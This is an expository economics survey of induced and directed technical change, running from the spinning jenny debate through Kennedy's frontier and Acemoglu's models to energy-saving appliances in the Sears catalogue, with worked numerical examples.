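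Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that in Allen's calculation the spinner buys an expensive machine and then leaves it idle for most of the year. They repeated it with her hours held constant, so that she produces three times as much yarn.

| Return on a jenny, central case | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Allen: same output, fewer hours | 38% | 2.5% |
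| Gragnolati and colleagues: same hours, more output | 138.8% | 53.5% |

On these figures the jenny was well worth buying in France too, so relative prices can't explain why French spinners ignored it. But the new calculation assumes that a spinner could sell three times as much yarn at the old rate. The first few buyers might have managed that, but if every spinner in a region had tried, the rate would probably have fallen. The return for most spinners presumably lay between the figures in the two rows, so it is hard to tell whether it would have cleared 15 percent in France.

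Both calculations favour England because a jenny cost about 134 days of a spinner's wages there and about 311 in France. That comparison depends on the wage figures, which are also in dispute. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have argued that English hand spinners earned much less than Allen supposed, and Allen has defended his figures. With his other assumptions unchanged, the English return would stay above 15 percent as long as a full day's spinning paid at least 3.8 pence. English wages would therefore have to be a good deal lower than he supposed to reverse his conclusion about adoption in England, though any reduction narrows the gap with France.

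High wages alone were not enough to induce invention. Wages were high in the Netherlands too, and Evan and Holý (2020), in *Induced Innovation and Economic Environment*, argue that invention also requires some other input to be cheap, as coal and raw cotton were in Britain. This is closer to Hicks than they suggest, since his claim was about relative prices. Allen attributes the Dutch case to the lack of a cotton industry. A Dutch inventor had the same reason as Hargreaves to save labour, but would have had no spinners at home to buy a spinning machine.

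## The objection that firms cut total cost, and Kennedy's model

McCloskey's complaint that a dollar saved is a dollar saved goes back to the economist W. E. G. Salter, who raised it against Hicks in 1960. A firm in a competitive market buys each input up to the point where the last pound spent on it brings in a pound of revenue. If the price of fuel doubles, the baker uses less until the last unit again earns its price. The last pound spent on fuel then brings in as much as the last pound spent on labour. As Hayami and Ruttan summarise the argument, entrepreneurs want profit "from whatever source". A change in input prices may affect which existing technology they choose, but it gives them no reason to prefer inventions that save one input over inventions that save another.

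Salter was right that firms want to cut total cost, but a firm with only that aim can still prefer one kind of research, because equal percentage cuts in two inputs can save different amounts of money. Suppose the price of fuel has doubled and the baker has adjusted as far as known methods allow. The table shows the value, per 1,000 loaves, of a discovery that cuts the need for one input by 10 percent. Before the price rise, such a discovery was worth £1 for either input.

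| σ between fuel and labour | Fuel's share of costs | Value of a 10% fuel saving | Value of a 10% labour saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | £1.71 | £1.21 |
| 1 | 50% | £1.41 | £1.41 |
| 2 | 33% | £0.89 | £1.78 |

Salter's conclusion holds exactly when σ is 1. Below 1, the baker gains more from research on fuel. Above 1, the baker has cut fuel use so much that research on labour is worth twice as much as research on fuel, even though fuel became more expensive.

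These figures assume that research saves a given percentage of an input. If a project could instead save either one unit of fuel or one hour of labour, fuel would be the better target at any σ, because a unit of fuel costs £2 and an hour of labour costs £1. Whether firms should look at an input's price or its share of costs therefore depends on whether research saves a given quantity or a given percentage.

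### Replies to Salter

Hayami and Ruttan replied that Salter's definition of technical change was too broad. Salter counted undeveloped designs as known methods and accepted that prices affect the choice among known methods, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

William Fellner kept the competitive firm but let it anticipate price changes. Suppose the baker can develop an oven that needs 8 units of fuel and 10 hours of labour, or one that needs 10 units and 8 hours. With both prices at £1, each oven costs £18 to run and the baker has no reason to prefer either. If the baker expects fuel to cost £2 for most of the oven's life, the fuel-saving oven will cost £26 to run and the other £28. On this account, firms would make no extra effort to save an input that is already expensive but has a steady price, which is not quite what Hicks claimed. For labour the difference may not matter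 much, because employers who have seen wages rise for generations will probably expect them to keep rising.

Salter's objection also leaves out the cost of research. If research on saving one input uses skill and money that could have gone toward saving another, as it does along Ahmad's curve, a firm has to compare the costs of obtaining each saving. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, analysed a profit-maximizing firm with a fixed research budget. They found that its best choice depends on its initial technology, relative input prices, and the relative costs of different kinds of advance.

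### Kennedy's model

In his 1964 model, Charles Kennedy accepted that firms care only about total cost. He wanted to explain why the shares of income going to labour and capital had seemed so stable while firms were rapidly replacing labour with capital. He argued that income shares, not prices, direct invention.

Binswanger (1972), in *Induced Innovation*, supposes that a technology that cuts labour requirements by 10 percent costs as much to develop as one that cuts capital requirements by 10 percent. If labour and capital each account for half of total cost, firms are indifferent between the two. If labour accounts for 60 percent, the labour-saving technology lowers total cost by 6 percent and the capital-saving one by only 4 percent, so every firm chooses to develop the labour-saving technology.

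In the general version, firms can mix the two kinds of research. Let Z be the other input, s_Z its income share, and g_L and g_Z the yearly growth rates of labour-augmenting and Z-augmenting technology. With the quantities of both inputs given, technology raises output at the rate

R = (1 − s_Z) × g_L + s_Z × g_Z.

Kennedy assumed that firms maximize R, which in a competitive economy means making unit costs fall as fast as possible at current prices. The innovation possibilities frontier limits them. This curve shows the highest g_L they can achieve for each g_Z, and it bends outward, so each further gain on one input requires a larger sacrifice on the other.

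Suppose the frontier is the quarter circle g_L² + g_Z² = (2%)². Firms do best where the rate at which they can trade one kind of progress for the other equals the ratio of the income shares. On a circle, this means g_Z/g_L = s_Z/s_L.

| Z's income share | g_Z | g_L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 1.99% | 1.81% |
| 0.3 | 0.79% | 1.84% | 1.52% |
| 0.5 | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| 0.7 | 1.84% | 0.79% | 1.52% |

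When Z's share is 0.3, firms could put all their effort into labour, and R would be 1.40 percent. If they give up 0.16 points of progress on labour, they gain 0.79 points on Z. The first change lowers R by 0.11 points and the second raises it by 0.24, so they put some effort into Z even though its share is smaller. But they would lose little by ignoring income shares, since dividing their effort equally would still give an R of 1.41 percent. The incentive to get the direction right is therefore rather weak on this frontier.

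### When income shares settle

The example so far takes the shares as given, but inventions change them. Multiplying the formula for relative marginal products by Z/L gives the ratio of the shares:

s_Z/s_L = [α/(1 − α)] × (A_Z Z / A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ).

A_Z Z and A_L L are the effective supplies of the two inputs, meaning each input's quantity multiplied by the technology that augments it. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so an input whose effective supply falls behind receives a larger share. Inventors then work more on that input, and its effective supply grows faster. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, explains that this continues until the two effective supplies grow at the same rate, after which the shares stay constant.

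Suppose σ is 0.5, labour grows by 1 percent a year, the quantity of Z is fixed, and Z's share starts at 30 percent. At first, effective labour grows by 2.84 percent a year (1.84 from invention and 1 from extra workers), while effective Z grows by 0.79 percent. Z's share therefore rises, and firms shift their research towards it. The shift ends when g_Z is 1.82 percent and g_L is 0.82 percent, because effective labour and effective Z then both grow by 1.82 percent. By then, Z's share has reached 69 percent.

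Output also grows by 1.82 percent a year in the end, down from 2.2 percent at the start. With fixed technology, output would have hit a ceiling. If firms had kept dividing their research effort equally, Z's share would have continued to rise towards 100 percent and growth would have slowed towards 1.41 percent. Redirecting research therefore helps, but slowly. In this example, Z's share takes about 57 years to rise from 30 to 50 percent and about 60 more to reach 60 percent.

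Redirection also has a limit, because progress on Z can never exceed 2 percent a year on this frontier. If labour grew faster than that, effective Z would keep falling behind even if all research went to it, and Z's share would approach 100 percent.

When Z is capital, its quantity also responds, because people save part of their income and invest it. Drandakis and Phelps (1966) added this to Kennedy's model in *A Model of Induced Invention, Growth and Distribution*. Suppose effective capital and effective labour end up growing at the same rate. Output must grow at that rate too, and so must the capital stock if people save a constant fraction of output. Effective capital then grows no faster than capital itself, so technical change does not augment capital. In the long run, all technical change augments labour, as growth theorists need it to for balanced growth. Acemoglu (2001) offers an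 intuition for this in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*. An economy can get more effective capital by accumulating or improving it, but with a constant workforce it can get more effective labour only through invention.

The frontier alone then determines labour's share. The quarter circle can't illustrate this, because firms starting from purely labour-augmenting change could gain a little capital-augmenting progress by giving up almost no labour-augmenting progress. Suppose instead that a small gain in capital-augmenting progress from that starting point means giving up half as much labour-augmenting progress. Firms will decline that trade only if labour's share is at least twice capital's, and labour's share settles at two-thirds. Neither the saving rate nor the exact value of σ affects this figure, as long as σ is below 1. The model was appealing because it seemed to explain both of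 the regularities that growth theorists had been assuming.

### When income shares diverge

If σ is above 1, the exponent in the formula is positive, so an input whose effective supply falls behind receives a smaller share. Firms then do less research on it, and its effective supply falls further behind. With σ = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, Z's share falls from 30 percent towards zero and nearly all research goes to labour. If Z's share had started above 69 percent, it would have risen towards 100 percent instead. A small difference in starting conditions can therefore decide which technology an economy ends up with.

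This does not necessarily harm the economy. As Z's share falls to zero, output growth approaches 3 percent a year, faster than when σ is 0.5, because the abundant input increasingly replaces the scarce one.

Stiglitz (2014), in *Unemployment and Innovation*, finds that in a version of the model with full employment, the economy oscillates as it converges if σ is below 1. The model can have several steady states if σ is below 1 when effective capital is very scarce or very plentiful relative to effective labour, but above 1 in between.

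Binswanger, relying on an argument of Ahmad's, thought that the case with σ above 1 made no sense in Kennedy's model. Kennedy assumed that the frontier stays the same whatever levels of technology inventors have already reached, so an economy that has spent a century improving labour can go on doing so on the same terms. Ahmad showed that this is equivalent to assuming a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1, for the long-run choice of techniques. A single technique can't allow more substitution than the whole set firms choose from, so its σ could not exceed 1.

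The same argument undermines the model's main achievement. Factor shares are stable by construction in a Cobb-Douglas function, so Kennedy had assumed much of what he set out to explain. If labour-augmenting inventions became harder to find after a long run of them, the shares might not settle at the level implied by his model, or at all.

### Evidence on income shares

Binswanger also found no clear relationship between input shares and the biases he had measured in American and Japanese farming. Changes in input prices alone could not explain all the biases either. Hayami and Ruttan had already judged that Kennedy's model could not serve as a productive basis for empirical research.

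National data are harder to interpret. Binswanger describes a study in which Fellner found that labour's share of American income was steady from 1920 to 1966, except for a rise from about 60 to 65 percent between 1948 and 1957. Capital per worker grew by 3.7 percent a year during those nine years, much faster than in the rest of the period. Fellner assumed that σ was below 1, which means that growth in capital per worker should have raised labour's share throughout. He inferred that labour-saving invention had offset this effect except when capital grew too fast for it to do so. This would fit a weak version of Kennedy's model, but Binswanger points out that it would equally fit a steady labour-saving bias unrelated to shares. If Kennedy's mechanism is as slow as in the example with σ = 0.5, nine years of data could hardly reveal it, but such a slow mechanism is also a doubtful explanation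 of why shares stayed steady from one decade to the next.

### Why the research programme stalled

Paul Samuelson, who had helped to develop the model, and William Nordhaus, in a sceptical 1973 article, both questioned its rule that firms choose whichever invention cuts costs fastest this year. A firm seeking profit would consider the savings over the invention's whole life, since cost shares may soon change.

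Economists at the time could not just replace this rule with profit maximization. Doubling the quantities of labour and Z doubles output, and doubling both technologies as well doubles it again. A firm that took prices as given and chose all four would always gain by becoming larger, so the problem would have no solution. The competitive market in Salter's objection would also leave firms no money for research. Because doubling labour and Z doubles output, paying each its marginal product uses up all of a firm's revenue.

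Research is also free in the model. Firms can choose any combination of improvements on the frontier, and they give up only the other improvements they could have had. The model can therefore explain which inventions firms choose, but not whether scarcity leads them to do more research in total. Christian (1993), in *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation*, notes that Binswanger's later model of research spending brought the pace of invention into the theory, although Binswanger could derive useful results only for two inputs and for research programmes that did not affect one another.

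Samuelson and Nordhaus thought Kennedy had made little real progress towards explaining technical change, because he took the set of possible improvements as given, much as earlier theorists had taken the set of production methods as given. Solow doubted that the frontier could stay fixed in the long run, since more research would push it outwards and developments within science would tilt it one way or the other. He also reports Samuelson's suggestion that the frontier might depend on the inputs' shares of cost, because an input that makes up 70 or 80 percent of costs offers inventors a larger target. In one version of this idea, both inputs always improve at the same rate, and the tendency towards labour-augmenting change disappears.

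After these criticisms, economists needed a model in which someone could profit from an invention while most firms still faced competition. In the 1980s, Paul Romer and Robert Lucas built growth models in which technology improves as a side effect of investment in capital or education. These models avoided the problem of firms that always want to be larger, but they did not help explain the direction of technical change, because nobody in them decides what to invent.

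Monopolistic competition offered a solution. In such a market, each seller is the only supplier of its own product but competes with sellers of similar ones. Around 1990, Romer and others used this to model inventors who hold exclusive rights to new machines and charge more than the machines cost to make. The margin pays for the research. The firms that buy the machines remain competitive and take the available technology as given, so for them doubling all inputs only doubles output. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, describes this "new growth theory" as a revival of the earlier work on induced innovation. In the first of these models, technology could improve in only one direction. In the late 1990s, Acemoglu and Michael Kiley gave inventors a choice of which input their machines would augment.

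## Acemoglu's view that price and market size pull in opposite directions

Acemoglu and Kiley first used their models to explain why college graduates' relative pay had risen in the United States even though their supply had grown for decades relative to that of other workers. With fixed technology, the growing supply should have lowered their relative pay. The standard explanation was that new technology favoured skilled workers, but this did not explain why the technology favoured them. Acemoglu's lecture slides add an opposite case from the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when interchangeable parts replaced skilled artisans, first in firearms and then in clocks, pumps and locks.

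Acemoglu's *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) proposed that inventors respond to the number of people who could use their inventions. More graduates make a larger market for the tools that graduates use. The same reasoning might apply to nineteenth-century Britain, where the number of unskilled workers in cities grew rapidly. His *Directed Technical Change* (2002) combined this effect with the older idea that scarcity makes an invention valuable, in a model that applies to any two inputs.

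### Separate machines for each input

Let Z stand for skilled workers and L for unskilled workers, though they could also be fuel and labour. Some firms make one intermediate good using Z and machines designed for Z, and others make a second using L and machines designed for L. Machines designed for one group are no use to the other, as with design software on an assembly line. Other firms combine the two goods into a final product. The elasticity of substitution between the two goods is ε.

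Output of the first good is

Y_Z = [1/(1 − β)] × (sum of x^(1−β) over all types of Z-machine) × Z^β.

Here x is the quantity of each type of machine, and β is the share of the good's revenue that goes to Z. Because each type of machine has diminishing returns, a firm produces more with one machine of each of ten types than with ten machines of one type. Technology improves when someone invents a new type. If N_Z is the number of types of Z-machine, increasing N_Z has the same effect as adding more Z, so N_Z represents Z-augmenting technology. Similarly, N_L represents L-augmenting technology.

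Each inventor holds a permanent patent on a machine and is its only seller. The firms that buy machines are competitive and take the available types as given, which is how the model avoids the problem that stopped the economists of the 1960s. Research money can go to either kind of machine, so it goes to the kind with the higher return.

To find the return, start with demand. If the Z-good sells for p_Z, its makers will buy (p_Z/machine price)^(1/β) × Z of each type. Since this demand has a constant elasticity, every inventor charges the same markup over cost. In suitable units, a machine costs 1 − β to make and sells for 1, which leaves a profit of β on each one. The total profit on one type of Z-machine is therefore β × p_Z^(1/β) × Z. Dividing by the matching expression for L gives

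profit on a Z-machine / profit on an L-machine = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) × (Z/L).

The first term is the price effect. When Z is scarce, the good made with it is expensive, so its makers will pay for more machines per worker. The second term is the market-size effect. Scarcity also means fewer workers to use the machines. A fall in Z raises the first term and lowers the second, so the formula does not yet show which way research will go.

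### Which effect wins

The price of the Z-good depends on how much of it firms make, which depends on Z and on the machines already invented. Working this through gives

(p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) ∝ (N_Z Z / N_L L)^(−1/σ), where σ = 1 + β(ε − 1).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and σ is the elasticity of substitution between Z and L themselves. It is below 1 exactly when ε is. Putting this into the profit formula gives

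relative profit ∝ (N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

The relative size of the two effects depends on σ. When σ is below 1, the price effect is larger, so a fall in Z/L raises the relative profit from inventing for Z. When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is larger, so the same fall lowers that relative profit. The two effects cancel when σ equals 1.

Suppose β is two-thirds and ε is a quarter, so that σ is 0.5, and that a new Z-machine initially earns as much as a new L-machine. If half of the skilled workers emigrate, Z/L halves and the relative price of the Z-good rises 2.52-fold. Its makers respond by buying more machines per worker, so the price effect multiplies the relative profit from a new Z-machine by 4. The market-size effect halves it, so a new Z-machine now earns twice as much as a new L-machine.

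Research then goes entirely to Z-machines. Each new type makes the Z-good more plentiful and lowers its price, which reduces the profit on the next type. Once N_Z/N_L has risen 1.41-fold, the two kinds of machine are equally profitable again, and from then on inventors work on both and N_Z and N_L grow at the same rate. Acemoglu proves that in this simple version of the model there is always only one kind of invention until the ratio reaches its long-run level. In Kennedy's model, by contrast, firms on a curved frontier usually do some of each throughout.

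The emigration also affects wages. The relative price of Z, here the skilled wage divided by the unskilled wage, follows the formula from the second section:

w_Z/w_L ∝ (N_Z/N_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (Z/L)^(−1/σ).

With technology fixed, the skilled wage rises 4-fold relative to the unskilled wage. The extra Z-augmenting technology offsets part of this increase, dividing it by 1.41, so the long-run rise is 2.83-fold. If skilled workers earned half of all income before the emigration, their share rises to 67 percent at first, then falls to 59 percent.

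The outcome is different at other values of σ. Every figure in the table is a multiple of its level before Z/L halved.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price effect on relative profit | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| Market-size effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative profit before research responds | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| N_Z/N_L in the long run | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
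| Relative price of Z, technology fixed | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| Relative price of Z, after research responds | 2.83 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

At σ = 2, inventors shift their efforts from the shrinking group of skilled workers to improving the machines of the unskilled workers who can replace them, until the skilled wage returns to its original level relative to the unskilled wage. At σ = 3, inventors shift even further toward those machines, and the relative wage of the remaining skilled workers falls to half its original level.

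### How far research builds on itself

The example assumes that a given amount of research yields the same number of new machines of either kind, however many already exist. In practice, a field with a long record of invention may be easier to advance. Acemoglu calls this state dependence and measures it with δ, which runs from 0 to 1. If S_Z scientists work on Z, the number of new Z-machines each year is

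η_Z × N_Z^((1+δ)/2) × N_L^((1−δ)/2) × S_Z,

and the expression for L swaps the two letters. The constants η_Z and η_L measure how productive each kind of research is. When δ is 0, past work in both fields helps both equally. When δ is 1, each field builds only on its own past.

An hour of research on Z now yields (η_Z/η_L) × (N_Z/N_L)^δ times as many machines as an hour on L. In the long run, that advantage times the relative profit must equal 1, or all scientists would move to one side. Solving for technology and then for the relative price of Z gives

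N_Z/N_L ∝ (Z/L)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ)) and w_Z/w_L ∝ (Z/L)^((σ+δ−2)/(1−δσ)).

At σ = 0.5, invention offsets more of the shortage when δ is higher. If Z/L halves, the relative price of Z settles at 2.83 times its old level when δ is 0, 2.52 times when δ is 0.5, and 2 times when δ is 1. In the last case N_Z/N_L doubles, so the effective supplies of the two inputs return to their old ratio, and so do the income shares.

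The last case is essentially Kennedy's model. The total profit on all Z-machines is a fixed fraction of Z's income, and the inventor of one more type gets an equal part of it. A larger N_Z makes each part smaller, but when δ is 1 it also makes research on Z proportionally more productive, so the two effects cancel. Inventors then compare only income shares, as Kennedy's firms did. Acemoglu's model therefore gives Kennedy's rule a basis in profit, but only in the extreme case where δ is 1. In general, inventors also have to consider how many rival machines share the market.

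The formulas hold only if δσ is below 1. Otherwise, each new Z-machine makes further research on Z more attractive, because the gain in research productivity outweighs the fall in profit. A small lead for either input then grows until all research goes to that input. When δ is 1, this happens whenever σ exceeds 1, which matches the diverging income shares in Kennedy's model.

### Weak and strong equilibrium bias

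When σ is below 1, inventors augment the scarce input, and when σ is above 1 they augment the abundant one. Yet the bias of technology always goes the same way. The relative wage formula shows that technology raises the relative marginal product of Z through the term (N_Z/N_L)^((σ−1)/σ). Substituting the long-run value of N_Z/N_L turns this into

(Z/L)^((σ−1)² / [σ(1−δσ)]).

The square keeps the exponent from being negative. When Z becomes more abundant, inventors augment L if σ = 0.5 and Z if σ = 2, and in both cases the new technology raises the relative demand for Z. Acemoglu uses the term weak equilibrium bias for this result, that technology becomes biased towards an input when the input becomes more abundant. The exception is σ = 1, where augmenting technology has no bias.

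Weak bias compares the demand for Z before and after the invention at given quantities. It does not determine whether the price of Z ends up higher or lower once the increase in its quantity is included. Under strong equilibrium bias the price ends up higher, so an input becomes more expensive relative to others because there is more of it. If δσ is below 1, this happens when σ is above 2 − δ, which makes the exponent in the wage formula positive. Without state dependence, σ has to exceed 2, as in the last column of the table.

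This is how the model can explain why the pay gap between graduates and other workers grew even as the supply of graduates grew. A later section discusses empirical tests of whether σ between the two groups is that high.

The range of σ that gives both strong bias and a stable outcome also shrinks as δ rises. It runs from 2 upwards when δ is 0, from 1.5 to 2 when δ is 0.5, and from 1.2 to 1.25 when δ is 0.8. Predictions within the range can be extreme. With δ = 0.5 and σ = 1.8, doubling Z/L would eventually raise N_Z/N_L 256-fold and the relative wage of skilled workers 8-fold. These numbers should not be taken literally, because they depend on the same exponents holding however far technology moves.

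### What this means for Hicks

Weak bias is consistent with Hicks's view, because technology biased towards the abundant input is biased against the scarce one. In the emigration example, inventors lower the relative demand for skilled workers, either by giving the remaining skilled workers better machines (at σ = 0.5) or by equipping unskilled workers to take over (at σ = 2).

In his slides, Acemoglu attributes weak bias to the market-size effect, which he says always dominates the price effect. This is confusing, because in the model's own profit formula the price effect dominates whenever σ is below 1, and inventors do turn to augmenting the scarce input. The resulting bias favours the abundant input only because augmenting an input reduces its relative marginal product when σ is low.

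Hicks wrote about expensive inputs, whereas the model is about scarce ones, and the difference matters when bias is strong. In the last column of the table, the relative price of Z first rises by 26 percent and later falls to half its original level. Inventors began their work in response to the higher price, but a researcher who compared only the start with the end would see technology shifting away from an input that had become cheaper, and might conclude that Hicks was wrong. Tests that relate long-run technology to long-run prices could therefore reject induced innovation where its effect was especially strong.

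The model describes how research divides between Z and L but does not determine whether scarcity increases the total amount of research. Acemoglu took up that question later in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*

### Do the results depend on the special assumptions?

The 2002 model assumes a convenient production function, a particular kind of monopoly and a particular way of doing research. In the lecture *General Theory of Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2007) concedes that the earlier results rested on a constant elasticity of substitution and on the "standard baggage" of growth models. Acemoglu's paper *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, published the same year, examines which results hold without these assumptions.

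The results about relative bias still hold as long as technology only augments inputs. Output can be any smooth, concave function of effective Z and effective L, provided the ratio of their marginal products depends only on the ratio of their quantities. The cost of developing the two technologies has to meet a similar condition. σ can then vary with the ratio of effective inputs, and the outcome depends on its value at the current ratio.

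This version leaves out research history. The cost of each technology rises with its level, and a parameter c measures how quickly the relative marginal cost of one technology rises as inventors push it ahead of the other. Acemoglu also calls this parameter δ, but he notes in a footnote that it works in the opposite direction to state dependence. Strong bias now requires σ above 2 + c, and a higher c means that invention relieves less of the shortage. If c is 1 and σ is 0.5, halving Z/L raises Z-augmenting technology only 1.26-fold relative to L-augmenting technology, and the relative price of Z settles at 3.17 times its old level.

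Weak relative bias can fail when inventors can do something other than augment inputs. Suppose output is Zθ + Lθ², where θ is the level of a technology that costs 2θ² to develop. With L equal to 1, the best choice of θ is Z/2, so if Z rises from 1 to 2, θ rises from 0.5 to 1. The marginal product of Z, which is θ, doubles, while the marginal product of L, which is θ², quadruples, so the greater abundance of Z has induced a technology biased against Z relative to L.

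Another of Acemoglu's examples lets inventors choose how easily the two inputs substitute for each other. When Z is already the more plentiful input, adding more of it can lead them to choose a technology that makes substitution harder, which lowers the relative price of Z. Big reorganisations of production, such as the move to factories or assembly lines, probably change how easily one input can replace another, so economists who study them cannot assume that technology only multiplies Z and L.

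### Absolute bias

Acemoglu replied by turning from relative bias, which compares the marginal products of two inputs, to absolute bias. A technology has absolute bias towards an input Z if it raises Z's marginal product at given quantities, whatever it does to the marginal product of the other input, L. Under much milder assumptions, when an input becomes more abundant, the technology this induces is always absolutely biased towards that input, or at least not against it.

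The proof is short for a single kind of technology. Let F(Z, θ) be output after paying for research, and let inventors choose the θ that makes F largest. If Z rises slightly, the best θ changes by −F_θZ/F_θθ, where the subscripts denote second derivatives. Each unit of that change alters the marginal product of Z by F_θZ. Multiplying the two gives

induced change in Z's marginal product = −(F_θZ)² / F_θθ.

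The denominator is negative because θ is at a maximum, so the expression is zero or positive. In words, if more Z makes a technology more worthwhile, then more of the technology must also make Z more productive, because the same derivative measures both effects.

This theorem covers small changes in supply. It extends to large changes only if the technology raises Z's marginal product over the whole range. In Acemoglu's counterexample, a technology raises Z's marginal product while Z is below 4 and lowers it above 4. If Z rises from 1 to 5, inventors develop more of the technology because it adds more to total output at 5 than at 1, but at 5 it lowers Z's marginal product.

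*Localized and Biased Technologies* describes the 2007 paper as extending the 2002 relationship between supplies and bias to more general technologies, but this is true only of absolute bias. Hicks's question is about saving one input relative to another, for which the 2007 paper gives both a theorem and counterexamples. Acemoglu points out that the counterexamples don't show that technology usually becomes biased against an abundant input. They do mean that weak relative bias depends on the kinds of invention available.

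### Why inventors and users must be different people

In ordinary production theory, a firm never buys more of an input because its price has risen. Firms adjust more in the long run than in the short run, but their demand curves still slope downwards. Under strong bias, the market price of an input rises with its supply, which seems to contradict this. Acemoglu shows that the two are consistent if one group chooses the technology and another chooses how much of the input to use.

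Suppose output after research costs is 4√Z + Zθ − θ²/2. A research firm takes Z as given, and its best choice is θ = Z. Other firms take θ as given, hire Z, and pay its marginal product, 2/√Z + θ.

| | θ | Price of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Z = 4, technology fixed | 1 | 2 |
| Z = 4, after technology responds | 4 | 5 |

With technology fixed, the larger supply lowers the price from 3 to 2. After the research firm responds, the price rises to 5, which is an example of strong absolute bias.

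If a single competitive firm chooses both Z and θ, and Z costs 3 a unit, its profit is 1.5 when Z and θ both equal 1. When both equal 4, its profit is 4, and it can keep raising profit by expanding. The starting point is therefore not an equilibrium for this firm. It was an equilibrium when separate firms made the two choices, because neither could gain by changing its own choice alone. A user who hired more Z would still have the old technology, and a research firm that improved the technology would still face the old amount of Z.

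Acemoglu's theorem generalises this. When technology varies continuously, strong absolute bias occurs where a joint change in Z and θ would bring a gain but neither side can gain alone. It cannot occur where even a joint change would bring no gain. When technology comes in separate jumps, strong bias is possible even if firms choose their own methods. Companies that develop machines commonly sell them to others, so it is reasonable to assume that the two roles are separate. This separation makes strong bias possible but does not make it likely, because the gain from a joint change still has to be large enough.

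### Inventions that improve only one method

A different objection comes from Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who in 1969 criticised economists for assuming that technical progress improves production at every ratio of capital to labour. They thought an invention was more likely to improve the method in use and perhaps a few similar ones. A better tractor is little help to a farmer who ploughs by hand. In the directed-change model, by contrast, an L-augmenting invention makes labour more productive whatever else the firm uses.

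If Atkinson and Stiglitz are right, technology can acquire a bias without any inventor responding to scarcity. Suppose firms learn from experience and so improve the methods they use most. A country with a lot of capital per worker will get better at capital-intensive methods, and may keep using them after its prices change because the alternatives have fallen behind.

Acemoglu objects that learning by doing cannot be the main source of progress when companies spend so much on research. He also replies that the general technology θ in the 2007 model can include improvements to single methods. The second reply is fair, but a model flexible enough to include these localised inventions loses the simple formulas and allows the counterexamples to relative bias.

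### What research costs

Samuelson and Nordhaus had complained that Kennedy took the set of possible improvements as given. Acemoglu's model explains why inventors choose a point on the frontier, but it still takes the productivity of each kind of research, η_Z and η_L, as given. Without state dependence, N_Z/N_L is proportional to (η_Z/η_L)^σ × (Z/L)^(σ−1). At σ = 0.5, a scientific advance that doubles η_Z raises N_Z/N_L 1.41-fold, and so does halving Z/L. The model separates these two causes, but someone who observed only the new machines could not tell which had happened, so Hicks's problem of telling autonomous inventions from induced ones remains.

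The 2007 paper also makes a less obvious assumption, that inventors pay for research in units of the final good. Acemoglu notes that the main results hold as long as different kinds of research use inputs in the same proportions. Suppose instead that only skilled workers can invent machines for skilled workers, and only unskilled workers can invent machines for unskilled workers. When half of the skilled workers leave, the profit on a machine for skilled workers still rises, but so does the wage of anyone who could invent one.

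With no state dependence, the profit formula then implies that N_Z/N_L moves in proportion to Z/L, whatever the value of σ, so halving Z/L halves N_Z/N_L. At σ = 0.5, the relative price of Z would then rise 8-fold in the long run, compared with 4-fold if technology did not change, so invention would make the shortage worse. Real research is seldom so specialised, but the case shows that a higher price for a scarce input does not guarantee that invention will ease the shortage if inventors need that input for their work.

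### Whose market counts

The market-size effect depends on customers who pay the inventor, and many of the people who use an invention may not pay for it. In Acemoglu's summary of a model he built with Fabrizio Zilibotti in 2001, all research takes place in rich countries, where skilled workers are relatively abundant. Poor countries can copy the results for free and do not enforce patents, so inventors earn nothing there and design for the mix of skills in rich countries. Poor countries use the same machines but have fewer people with the skills to make the most of them, so their measured productivity is lower. They would be richer relative to rich countries if inventors had designed for the world's mix of skills.

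An input can thus be abundant worldwide and still attract little invention. Without patents in rich countries, the same model would have no private research, because competition would remove the profit that pays for it.

Research on medicines gives the market-size effect some support. Acemoglu cites his study with Joshua Linn, which found that when demographic change increased demand for a type of drug, more new drugs of that type reached the American market. Amy Finkelstein similarly found that clinical trials of vaccines increased after government policy raised demand for them. These studies show that inventors respond to demand, but not what happens when an input becomes scarce. In that case, the price effect works against the market-size effect, and the outcome depends on σ.

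## Do energy prices and regulation redirect invention?

Energy provides a more direct test of Hicks's claim than medicines do. The price of energy rose steeply after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 and fell in the 1980s, mostly for reasons unrelated to invention. Economists also have better records for energy than for farming. Patent offices sort inventions by purpose, and decades of retailers' catalogues list the energy use and price of appliances.

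### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins tried to separate invention from substitution by studying appliances in the catalogues of the American retailer Sears. They collected data on 735 room air conditioners offered from 1958 to 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988, and 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993.

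In any year, the models on offer reveal a trade-off between what an appliance costs to make and how much energy it uses. In simplified form, they estimated

ln k = a + b₁ ln f + b₂ ln c,

where k is the product's cost, f is its energy use per hour and c is its heating or cooling capacity. They measured k by dividing the catalogue price by an index of manufacturers' input prices, which assumes a constant profit margin. The coefficient b₁ is negative because models that use less energy cost more. In 1975, a 10 percent cut in energy use added about 4 percent to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12 percent to that of a central air conditioner and 40 percent to that of a water heater.

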